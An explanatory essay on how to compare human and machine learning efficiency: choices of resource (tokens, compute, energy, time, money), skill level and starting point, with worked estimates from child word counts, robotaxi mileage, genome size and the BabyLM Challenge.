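# Units for comparing human and machine learning efficiency

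## What it means to compare how efficiently people and machines learn

People and artificial intelligence (AI) systems both acquire skills from experience, and researchers disagree about which does so more efficiently. The answer depends on what one counts. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) estimates that a person hears and reads roughly 200 million words before adulthood. Developers train a frontier language model, one of the most capable text-producing systems of its time, on tens of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). By that count, the person needs about a hundred thousand times less data. But the model's final training run takes months, compared with twenty years for the person.

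Learning efficiency means how little of a named resource a learner uses to reach a stated level of skill. If R(S) stands for the amount of the resource that a learner has used by the time it reaches skill S, then the comparison is a ratio:

R_model(S) / R_person(S)

Learning efficiency can be compared by dividing the amount of a resource the machine uses by the amount the person uses. A ratio above 1 favours the person, and a ratio below 1 favours the machine. For tokens, 20 trillion divided by 200 million gives 100,000. For calendar time, a quarter of a year divided by twenty years gives 1/80. The same comparison therefore favours the person on tokens and the machine on time. These results are compatible because they measure the use of different resources.

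Both ratios depend on the adult and the model having reached the same S, which is only loosely true. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, leading systems match specialists on standardised examinations in law and chemistry but still fail at some basic tasks.

### How a language model learns and how people use it

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Each connection's strength is a number called a parameter. People often compare a parameter to a synapse, the junction between two brain cells, though nobody has shown that the two do the same amount of work.

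Training is the phase in which data change the parameters. It begins with pretraining. Software feeds the network a passage of text, and at each position the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

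Most companies keep their training details secret, but a group at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has published in full how it trained one large model. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a network of 375 billion parameters, about 23 billion of which are used to process any one token. The team updated the parameters 450,000 times, using about 34 million tokens each time, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens. It then trained the model on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text.

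The amount of text in a token varies between models, so two models can train on identical text and report different token counts. The large K2 models have a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, and the smallest has one of about 64,000. The smaller vocabulary contains fewer whole words, so it splits the same text into more tokens. The team had to allow 40,000 tokens for passages it had prepared to fit in 32,000.

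Reinforcement learning follows pretraining and resembles practice more than reading. In K2's case, the model searched the web, used software tools or answered scientific questions, a checking program scored the outcome, and the training software adjusted the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The team trained a separate copy of the model in each of five fields, merged the copies, and then trained the merged model to imitate worked demonstrations. Patel notes that a student might attempt a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a common reinforcement learning method has the model make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

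Inference is the use of the trained model to produce answers. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, but a model can still learn from the text it is given. Samuel Knoche (2026) points out in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* that a frontier model will often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after a single example. People have no such division between phases because the brain keeps learning while it works, so whoever makes the comparison chooses where to draw any line between a person's training and performance.

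### The five resources

Most published comparisons count one of five things.

| Resource | Unit of the total | For a person | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Words, tokens, bits, games or actions | What the person has heard, seen, read or practised | What the training runs process |
| Computation | FLOP (arithmetic operations) | Estimated operations in the brain | Operations that the chips perform |
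| Energy | Watt-hours | Energy the brain consumes | Electricity for chips and cooling |
| Time | Days or years | Age, or hours of practice | Length of the training run |
| Money | Dollars | Upbringing and schooling | Chips, power, data and staff |

Data efficiency, which much of the literature calls sample efficiency, is how efficiently a learner uses data. Someone who says without qualification that people learn more efficiently than machines usually means that people are more data-efficient.

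Computation is hard to measure in people. Researchers can calculate a chip's operations from its design and workload, but they cannot count a brain's operations directly, so every estimate depends on a theory of what a synapse computes. For machines, time is ambiguous because many chips or simulated games can run in parallel, and their summed time can be far longer than wall-clock time, the time that passes on the calendar. The K2 Team's figure of 13.3 days for everything after the main text training counts parallel runs once and leaves out the gaps between stages, when staff were preparing data or jobs were waiting in a queue.

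Measuring efficiency in money raises the question of how many users share the cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the resources to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody would spend that to educate one worker, but a company can run any number of copies of a trained model. Spreading the one-time cost over all the copies, which is called amortization, can make even inefficient training cheap per copy.

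Developers also exchange one resource for another, which makes comparisons with people less reliable. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) lists three recent open models that trained on between 15.5 and 32 trillion tokens and gives a commercial reason for using so much data. Developers pay for extra training once but pay for inference on every token the model serves, so it makes sense to train a smaller model on more text. Part of the gap between human and machine data therefore reflects a commercial choice. Developers also use computation to produce training data. The K2 training corpus includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text generated by software. A person's 200 million words include nothing comparable, unless thinking is counted as a way of generating data.

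### Totals and rates

Each resource has a total, and most also have a rate, the amount per unit of time. Confusing the two can easily make a comparison badly wrong.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The total work in a computation is measured in FLOP, and the speed of the hardware is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s completes 10^18 FLOP in 1,000 seconds, and a chip half as fast takes 2,000 seconds to complete the same total. The word "compute" is ambiguous because people use it for the total, the speed and the hardware.

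A watt measures the rate of energy use, and a watt-hour measures the total. The chips that trained the K2 models are rated at 700 watts each, so one running at full load for a day uses 700 × 24 = 16,800 watt-hours, or 16.8 kilowatt-hours. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 0.48 kilowatt-hours a day. The chip's rated power is 35 times the brain's, but that ratio doesn't measure how efficiently either one learns. *More than MACs* (2025) objects to comparisons of this sort because they ignore how much work each device does in the same time.

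The same confusion can inflate a published ratio. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) compares the gigawatt-hours used to train a language model with the brain's consumption of under one kilowatt-hour a day, and calls the brain's figure a million times smaller even after allowing for the difference in training time. Suppose a training run uses one gigawatt-hour over 100 days. A 20-watt brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in twenty years, so the run uses about 285 times as much energy. The run's average power is about 417 kilowatts, or about 21,000 times the brain's. For this run, the ratio reaches a million only if one divides the energy of the whole run by the energy the brain uses in a single day. A bigger run would raise all three ratios in proportion.

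A machine's power draw can change greatly while the total energy it uses to learn something hardly changes. The essay *Brain Efficiency* considers a brain-like machine that draws 10 watts at a brain's pace, about a thousand steps a second, and estimates that it would draw about 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second. The faster version would use a thousand times the power but finish any given piece of learning in a thousandth of the time, so it would use the same energy. It is therefore a far better learner than the slow version when measured by time, but not when measured by energy.

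### What people infer from the gap

The choice of unit matters more because people base forecasts and policy on the comparison. Most of the argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can think, plan and learn as broadly and as well as a person.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) expects someone to find a way to build AGI with far less computing power. He points to the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from a random state and is simple enough for a small genome to specify. He argues that a chip could run such an algorithm too. He guesses that AGI will need about as much hardware as one consumer gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch, and a thousandth of the training computation that language models used in 2022. If he is right, tens of thousands of people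 could eventually train an AGI, and governments would gain little by monitoring large data centres.

Byrnes says his guess rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and in a comment under Knoche's post he adds that data efficiency is not his main reason. Correcting the word counts would therefore leave most of his forecast unchanged. He also concedes that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with the vast training sets of self-driving cars is unfair, because the teenager brings a lifetime of other experience. His own test holds the data fixed by giving the machine comparable experience, and he argues that no general algorithm known today could learn to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds.

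Bouchard (2025) starts from a similar observation in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, naming data efficiency as one of six problems that basic research has yet to solve, alongside others such as continual learning and reliability. Bouchard argues that more data and more chips will not solve them, so AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years, and nobody can usefully guess beyond that. But needing far more data implies that AGI is far away only if developers cannot supply that data. This assumption is plausible for skills that leave few records or change faster than anyone can collect examples, but much weaker for common office work.

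Patel accepts the gap and makes this same point against the pessimists. He says that training a model may be vastly more wasteful than training a person and still be very profitable once the cost is spread over billions of sessions. He concludes from the gap that the human learning process is on "a different scaling curve altogether". A scaling curve relates a model's errors to its size and its amount of training data. In the formula Patel uses, size and data reduce error through separate terms, and he calculates that even an infinitely large model would cut the data needed for the same result by a factor of only about ten. He puts the human advantage at a factor of somewhere between thousands and millions, so the brain's greater size cannot account for it.

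That argument depends on its estimate of the human advantage. If a fair count reduced the gap to a factor of ten, size alone could account for it. Patel knows this and defends the large figure, partly by pointing to what happens after pretraining. He says an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while a model already trained on trillions of tokens still needs a great many expert demonstrations for each new skill.

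Knoche argues that most of the gap in learning efficiency between people and machines comes from unfair comparisons. Critics compare people, who arrive at a task with evolved instincts and years of experience, with networks that start from random numbers. Children get words together with sights, sounds and touch, while a text-only model gets only text. A network that steers a car has to run on a computer in the car, and is thousands of times smaller than a brain if one parameter counts as one synapse. Developers have also had little commercial reason to use less data. Knoche thinks that some real difference remains and that known techniques could close much of it, such as letting a system practise inside its own learned simulation of the world. But most of those techniques reduce the data needed by using more computation. If that is right, the gap is not evidence that a gaming card could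 be enough for AGI, and regulators are right to track large data centres. The gap also does not show that AGI is far off. Knoche thinks that even a permanent hundredfold disadvantage in data would not prevent rapid automation of jobs.

Knoche's post originally said that Byrnes and Bouchard had reached nearly opposite conclusions, but Knoche changed the sentence after Byrnes replied that the two positions looked compatible to him. Byrnes and Bouchard both think current algorithms lack something fundamental. They disagree about how soon someone might supply it and how dangerous that would be, and the size of the data gap does not settle either question.

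Writers who measure efficiency in energy draw different lessons from it. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, estimate that the brain uses orders of magnitude less energy for learning over a lifetime than AI systems do, and look to it for ideas for making machines more efficient. *Brain Efficiency* uses energy to forecast how suddenly AI might outstrip people. If the brain used a million times more energy than physics requires, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after machines matched the brain, which would leave room for an abrupt rise. The essay instead estimates, without counting the words a child hears, that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit, and so expects a slower rise.

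## Fixing the skill level and the starting point

To calculate the ratio R_model(S) / R_person(S), we must fix the skill level S that both learners have to reach and the point from which we start counting R. Published comparisons often omit both, and changing either can change the ratio by a factor of thousands.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a high score on a task reveals little about how well a system learns, because developers can reach any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills over a stated range of tasks. Tasks count for more when the behaviour that worked in training is not enough to pass the test. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, disputes this definition. It accepts that efficient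 learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it, though Chollet claims only that his definition is useful.

His rules for comparing people with machines don't depend on who is right in that argument. Both learners should be able to learn the same range of tasks. Whoever makes the comparison should choose a level of skill that both can reach, list the knowledge each starts with, and then count the experience each uses to reach that level.

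### Choosing the skill

A frontier model and a person have no single skill level in common. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) observe in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that AI passes the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. R_model(S) is undefined when S is the skill of doing the dishes, because no machine has reached it, and R_person(S) is undefined when S is the full breadth of a model's written knowledge, because nobody lives long enough to read that much.

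Between those extremes, the ratio depends heavily on the skill chosen. For a narrow task, such as using an unfamiliar notation, a trained model often needs only one example, and so does a person, which gives a ratio of 1 if earlier learning doesn't count.

The usual ratio of 100,000 is based on all 20 trillion tokens of a frontier model's training text, but much of that text goes towards knowledge that no school-leaver has. If the model matched a school-leaver's command of language and facts a tenth of the way through training, the ratio for those abilities would be 10,000.

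Suppose that a thousand specialists could together match the whole breadth of the model's written knowledge. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person awake for 16 hours a day takes in about 12 million words a year. Ten years of specialist work would add 117 million words to the 200 million from childhood, so the thousand specialists would have taken in 317 billion words. The ratio falls to 63. Counting the childhood words only once, since children mostly learn the same things, raises it to about 170. The number of specialists is only an assumption, and with a hundred the first ratio would be about 630, but all of these figures are far below 100,000.

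An employer filling one post needs the narrow ratio, but judging whether a developer used its training data well requires the broad one, because the data contributed to all of the model's abilities.

A narrow task can also be unrepresentative. Chollet notes that people find close to the shortest route through a small set of points, apparently using visual strategies that evolved for getting around. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. A comparison built from tasks that suit these evolved strategies will make people look like better general learners than they are.

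### Choosing the starting point

A person's count can start with evolution, at birth or at the first practice session. Each has a rough counterpart for machines.

| Person's count starts with | Machine's count starts with | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Earlier models and design work | How much trial and error went into producing this learner? |
| Birth | Random parameters | How much experience does it take to build broad competence? |
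| First practice | A pretrained model | How much more does an educated learner need for one new skill? |

Evolution and design work belong in the same category because both shape a learner before it has any experience of its own. Both are hard to count. Design work includes decades of published research and many abandoned experiments, and earlier models may have written part of the training text.

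A newborn and a model with random parameters are a closer match, but the newborn already has some innate knowledge. Chollet adopts Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that lists four kinds of innate assumption. Infants expect objects to hold together and persist, expect agents to pursue goals, have a sense of small numbers, and grasp basic geometry such as distance and containment. Chollet recommends comparing only learners with similar prior knowledge, since measuring that knowledge fully is impractical. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) identifies the same obstacle to applying his measure, since someone has to decide how much weight to give inborn structure relative to experience.

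Knoche criticises the mismatch in comparing a person at first practice with a machine at random parameters. That comparison does suit the practical question of how much new data a company must collect if it trains a network from scratch instead of hiring someone, but it can't show whether the person or the network has the better method of learning.

Chollet's mathematics shows what a late starting point leaves out. Take the shortest computer program that performs a task at the required level. A learner's priors are the fraction of that program that its initial state already supplies. Its experience is the relevant information it meets during training that is still new to it, added up over every step and divided by the length of the same program. The sum of the two is the denominator of his measure:

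efficiency ∝ (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (priors + experience)

Suppose the program is 1,000 bits long, and a learner has 100 of those bits at birth and picks up 800 more before its first lesson. If it learns everything the first time it sees it, priors plus experience come to 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 counted from birth, and 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 counted from the first lesson. A slower learner that has to see everything twice scores 0.1 + 1.8 = 1.9 from birth but only 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 from the first lesson. Starting the count late hides most of the slower learner's inefficiency, and would do the same for a language model measured only after pretraining.

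### Learning to drive

Driving is the most popular example of the gap. Patel says a teenager practices for about 20 hours, and Byrnes says 30. Thirty hours at an average of 30 miles an hour is 900 miles.

The machines' totals are much larger. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety data. In late October, Alphabet's chief executive put Waymo's autonomous driving at more than 300 million miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Tesla cars with their owners at the wheel had driven more than 27.5 billion kilometres, or about 17 billion miles, using its driver-assistance system by November, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里。* (2026). Tesla's robotaxis have covered 10 million miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous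 Miles*, says Tesla did not make clear whether this includes supervised driving.

The table converts these distances to hours at 30 miles an hour. It then divides those hours by 30 hours of practice, and separately by the 93,440 waking hours in 16 years, at 16 hours a day.

| Distance driven | Hours | Ratio to practice | Ratio to waking life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 300 million miles | 10 million | 330,000 | 110 |
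| Tesla owners, 17 billion miles | 570 million | 19 million | 6,100 |
| Tesla robotaxis, 10 million miles | 330,000 | 11,000 | 4 |

Counting childhood as part of human learning cuts every ratio by a factor of about 3,100. Patel says machines need at least three to four orders of magnitude more data than humans even with childhood included, which fits the distance Tesla owners have driven but not the distance Waymo has driven.

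However, these distances measure how far the fleets have driven, and the amount of driving used to train them could be much smaller or larger. Waymo's driverless miles come from a system that was already good enough to carry passengers. A company can train on a small selection of what its cars record, or add simulated driving and train on far more.

The skill levels also differ. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, and most of those drivers are well past their first 30 hours. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as equating 220 million miles with over 250 human lifetimes of driving, or at most 880,000 miles per lifetime. A person halfway through would have driven up to 440,000 miles. Waymo's 300 million miles is about 680 times that, compared with 330,000 times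 the novice's 900 miles. Both human totals are counted from the first lesson. But Waymo's advantage covers a narrower skill, because its comparison is limited to five metropolitan areas and excludes freeways, while a teenager can drive in an unfamiliar town.

Knoche describes driving lessons as fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, after about two decades of pretraining. Byrnes replies that no known general algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even with 18 years of prior experience. He argues that such a method would be so much easier than what Waymo and Tesla do that someone would already have used it, and nobody has. He also rejects two other explanations for why nobody has, that the resulting model would be too big for a car's computer and that it would need unaffordable amounts of computation.

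Knoche thinks the size of the car's computer is an obstacle. He gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, a system that learns to play games by planning inside its own model of them, could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied real driving. This version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard hardware. Two years of non-stop driving is 17,520 hours, which is less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life but about 580 times the teenager's practice. So even if Knoche is right, the machine would not pass Byrnes's test, which allows general experience first and then only 30 hours at the wheel. Knoche agrees that a few ideas are still missing for learning in that way. The lack of any system that can do it is good evidence that nobody knows how to build one that needs little computing power. It is weaker evidence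 about methods that need much more, since car companies need software that fits in a car.

### What people bring to an unfamiliar game

The driving example can't show how much earlier knowledge contributes to how quickly a person learns, because nobody can take that knowledge away. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, made some of it useless. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, collects a key and reaches a door. Then they changed the pictures but kept the layout, the rules and the shortest route the same.

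The team recruited 120 people online for each version and let nobody play twice. Players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but nobody told them the goal.

| Version | Average minutes | Deaths in the game | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
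| Empty space textured to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues masked | 20 or more | 40 | About 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. With all the cues masked, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the team raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average for that version probably understates the difficulty, since the slowest players were most likely to quit and nobody could play for more than 30 minutes.

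The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested a machine on a smaller one. Forty people needed about 3,000 key presses on average to finish it, and another forty needed about 6,500 to finish a version with meaningless pictures. A reinforcement learning program that sought out unfamiliar situations took about 4 million actions with either version. The ratio of machine actions to human key presses therefore fell from about 1,300 to about 600, entirely because people did worse without meaningful pictures. If masking every cue slowed people by a factor of 11, as it did in the large game, the ratio would be about 120. People would still have a big advantage, but they would also still have a lot of useful knowledge, including that things fall down and that the left arrow moves a character left.

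The averages overstate the machine's performance because they include only runs in which the program succeeded. The program also had some prior knowledge. Removing the meanings of objects made no significant difference to it, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The team attributes this to a built-in tendency of the program's type of neural network to treat similar-looking parts of an image alike. Even a network with random parameters starts with whatever its designers built into its structure.

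Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people assumed that a princess was the goal, headed straight for her, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

These experiments show that first practice is a late starting point for measuring an adult's learning. They don't show how much of the adult's earlier knowledge came from evolution, since people learn about keys and ladders after birth. According to research that Dubey and colleagues review, two-month-old infants already expect objects to move as connected wholes, but children don't recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until around 18 to 24 months.

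### Evolution and the size of the genome

Some people defend machines' learning efficiency by arguing that evolution was the brain's pretraining, so a fair count would add billions of years of ancestors' experience to the child's own. Patel objects that the genome is too small to store what pretraining produces. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, compared with terabytes for a frontier model.

His figure is too high, and correcting it strengthens his argument. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it takes two bits to record:

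3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes

The genome takes up three gigabytes as a text file, with one eight-bit character per base. Patel adds that only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins, which would be 7.5 to 15 megabytes at two bits per base, though other parts of the genome help control when and where the body makes those proteins.

The large K2 model's 375 billion parameters take up 750 gigabytes at two bytes each, a thousand times as much as the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses by Patel's count, so the genome has about one bit for every 17,000 of them, too few to specify their strengths one by one. The brain therefore doesn't inherit anything like a pretrained model's parameters.

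Evolution could still have supplied something valuable. Patel suggests that it found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the measures of error that a learner tries to reduce. Such instructions can be short, and so can a few assumptions about objects and space that would help a child learn to see and, later, a teenager learn to drive. Chollet describes evolution as a very narrow channel that can record only facts that stayed stable for a very long time and affected survival. It could therefore have given us a sense of three-dimensional space, but not knowledge of traffic laws or written English.

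The size of the genome limits how much information evolution could pass on, but not how much trial and error went into finding that information. Similarly, a research team can spend years running thousands of experiments to develop a training program that fits in a small file. The evolution of the brain is therefore best compared with the design of a neural network, and a child's learning with the training of the network's parameters.

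### Adding one skill to a trained model

Patel's point about the data a trained model needs for each new skill is also a reply to the evolution argument, because it holds even if pretraining isn't counted. He says each added skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example answers, draw up marking criteria and explain their reasoning. He cites job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work.

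Patel's argument is better than the one from word counts because both learners start with an education, but it still doesn't hold the skill level fixed. A company that hires hundreds of experts wants a model that can handle millions of customers' documents, while an office trainee only has to handle one employer's documents. Patel's evidence is the size of the data industry and the kind of work it advertises, and neither shows how many examples a model needs to match a competent trainee.

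Knoche's examples support the opposite conclusion. A model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once, and can learn a project's coding conventions within a session. Either would be a good result for a programmer. But these are small additions to something the model already does well, and it loses them when the session ends unless someone supplies the text again. Training on the experts' demonstrations changes the model's parameters, so the skill remains available to every later user. A comparison that starts from a pretrained model therefore has to specify both how good the new skill must be and whether it must last.

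## Counting data in words, tokens and games

To count a person's exposure to language, multiply the words they meet in an hour by their waking hours:

words = words per hour × waking hours per day × days

Nobody has recorded a whole childhood, so every published estimate of the total number of words a child hears is extrapolated from a short sample to many years. These estimates differ by a factor of about ten.

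Some of the best measurements of the speech children hear come from small recorders they wear in a pocket. In one American project, 329 families in the Denver area recorded whole days, and software counted the adult words spoken near the child. The children heard about 12,300 words in a 12-hour day, or roughly 1,000 an hour, and the rate hardly changed between the ages of five months and four years. The count includes speech the child overheard, but leaves out television, other children, overlapping adult speech and reading. Reading matters more as children grow up, and an hour of it at 200 words a minute adds 12,000 words, about as many as the recorders picked up in a day.

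Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, draw on these recordings for their estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. That gives 24 to 84 million by age 12, which they round up to 100 million. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, starts from transcripts of 42 children and gets a higher rate:

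1,537 words per hour × 12 hours × 30.4 days = 561,000 words a month

Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, assume 30,000 words a day. They take the figure from a 1995 study that also supplied some of Frank's transcripts. The researchers recorded each family for one hour a month, typically in the early evening, when families talk more than usual, so extrapolating from that hour to a whole day probably overestimates the total. Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, includes reading as well as speech.

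| Basis of the estimate | Words a day | By age 12 | By age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket recorders, adult speech only | 12,300 | 54 million | 81 million |
| 2 to 7 million words a year | 5,500–19,000 | 24–84 million | 36–126 million |
| 1,537 words an hour for 12 hours | 18,400 | 81 million | 121 million |
| 30,000 words a day | 30,000 | 131 million | 197 million |
| 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours | 32,000 | 140 million | 210 million |

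The first four rows extend rates measured in small children to age 18, and nobody has checked whether those rates hold that long. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) cites an even higher figure, about 350 million words for an average college-age person.

Children also differ greatly in how many words they hear. In Frank's data, a child one standard deviation above the typical rate hears 1.71 times as many words. Warstadt and colleagues note that the amount of speech addressed to children can vary by a factor of ten or more across cultures and social classes. Children who hear little speech still learn to talk, so an estimate of how many words a person needs in order to speak a language should use the low end of the range. An estimate of how many words an educated adult has encountered should use the high end.

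### From words to tokens

The familiar ratio of 100,000 comes from dividing a model's tokens by a person's words, which are different units. Houghton and colleagues split the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus into 150 million tokens, or 1.5 per word, using a small vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. In Frank's data, 24 million words of speech to and by children became about 47 million tokens, or nearly 2 per word. With the larger vocabularies of commercial models, a token averages about four characters of English. A word and the space after it average a little over five characters, so there are about 1.3 tokens per word.

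A person's 200 million words are 260 million tokens at 1.3 tokens per word, or 400 million at 2. A corpus of 20 trillion tokens is 100,000 times the person's word count, but only 50,000 to 77,000 times their token count.

The conversion turns out to be the least of the uncertainties. Published training totals for large open models run from about 15 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 to 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Combining the extremes gives:

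- lowest ratio: 15 trillion ÷ (350 million × 2) ≈ 21,000
- highest ratio: 40 trillion ÷ (36 million × 1.3) ≈ 850,000

The estimate of human exposure accounts for a factor of about ten between these two figures, the choice of model for 2.7, and the conversion from words to tokens for 1.5. A middle case of 121 million words, 1.5 tokens per word and 20 trillion tokens gives a ratio of about 110,000. The familiar figure is reasonable, but only because its high word count and missing conversion roughly cancel out. Patel also calls the gap close to a millionfold. With 200 million words and no conversion, that would require a corpus of 200 trillion tokens. The companies that might have one don't publish their totals.

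The ratio also depends on the date of the comparison. Ziv and colleagues put the training data of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at about 8 billion tokens. At 1.5 tokens per word, that is 27 times a person's 200 million words. The ratio has since grown more than a thousandfold, as developers trained more capable models on more text.

### What a token count leaves out

A total of 16 trillion tokens could mean 16 trillion tokens of unique text or 4 trillion that the model read four times. Knoche cites evidence that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as fresh text, so the difference matters little for the model's quality. Which count to use depends on the comparison. A pocket recorder counts the words of a bedtime story every time the story is read, so the comparable figure for a machine is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. The amount of text a developer had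 to collect is measured by the number of tokens of unique text.

Synthetic text, like the 10 trillion tokens in K2's corpus, contains no observations of the world beyond what the software that generated it already had. Leaving it out of a count of training data is defensible if the count includes the text on which the generating model was trained. The first edition of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on a child-sized number of words, followed this logic. Entrants could generate as much text as they liked with a model trained only on the competition's corpus.

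*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a new track in which a small student model learns from the corrections of a larger teacher. The student may see at most 100 million words it didn't write, including the teacher's, and may write at most 100 million of its own. One of the permitted teachers is a version of Llama 3.1, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, none of which count toward the student's limit. A human pupil's word count likewise leaves out everything the teacher has read. The rule is therefore fair for comparing a pupil with a student model, but it can't show that 100 million words are enough to produce the skill from scratch.

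Reinforcement learning adds text that a pretraining total omits altogether. Suppose a developer has 100,000 tasks, lets the model attempt each one 1,000 times, and each attempt runs to 5,000 tokens:

100,000 × 1,000 × 5,000 = 500 billion tokens

A student who tried each of the same tasks twice would have seen as many tasks but made a five-hundredth as many attempts. The right count depends on what is scarce. A company that has to pay experts to write the tasks will count tasks. Someone comparing methods of learning should count attempts, because they measure how much practice each learner got.

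### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge tests whether a language model can learn any English without trillions of tokens of training data. Its main track allows 100 million words, and a smaller one allows 10 million, which is roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. For the first edition, in 2023, Warstadt and colleagues assembled a corpus that was a little over half speech, much of it film subtitles. The rest was text such as children's books and simple encyclopedia articles. Speech addressed to children made up only 5% of the corpus because so little of it has been transcribed.

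Entrants submitted 31 papers. On the challenge's own tests, the best models beat Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of tokens. Many entrants trained their models on easy text before hard text, but this mostly didn't help. Wilcox (2025) concludes that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet by a mechanism that could plausibly resemble a child's.

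Scores from the 2026 edition were uneven. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) compares a standard GPT-2 model with several others, all trained on the 100-million-word corpus. A model that learned how to split words into pieces during training scored best.

| Test | What the model has to prefer | Chance | GPT-2 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | The grammatical sentence of a pair | 50 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
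| EWoK | The sentence that fits everyday knowledge | 50 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| COMPS | The correct statement about a thing's properties | 50 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Entity tracking | The right contents of a box after several moves | 20 | 16.9 | 22.3 |

The models have learned a good deal of grammar but very little about the world, and even in grammar they are behind people. On BLiMP, individual English speakers chose the intended sentence 88.6% of the time, and their pooled judgments matched it 96.4% of the time. The test is also lenient on models. As Ziv and colleagues point out about this way of scoring, a model succeeds if it gives the grammatical sentence even a slightly higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

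For the modest skill of scoring 78% on a grammar test, the ratio of machine words to human words is close to 1 rather than 100,000. By the middle estimates, a 12-year-old has heard 54 to 81 million words, and the model's corpus had 100 million, though the model saw it more than once. The 2023 rules did not limit repeated passes, partly because people also revisit their memories. In 2025, after noticing that models with more passes did better, the organisers capped the total at a billion words, or ten passes over the full corpus. That is 12 to 19 times what the 12-year-old has heard.

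*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules still let entrants use as many operations per word as they like. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that models trained with more computation scored markedly better on the same word budget. This connection weakened after the organisers capped the number of passes over the data. Adding pictures has not helped so far. No entry in the second edition's image-and-text track beat the organisers' own models, and Charpentier and colleagues say that such models remain hard to train. The 2026 edition, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same budgets and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

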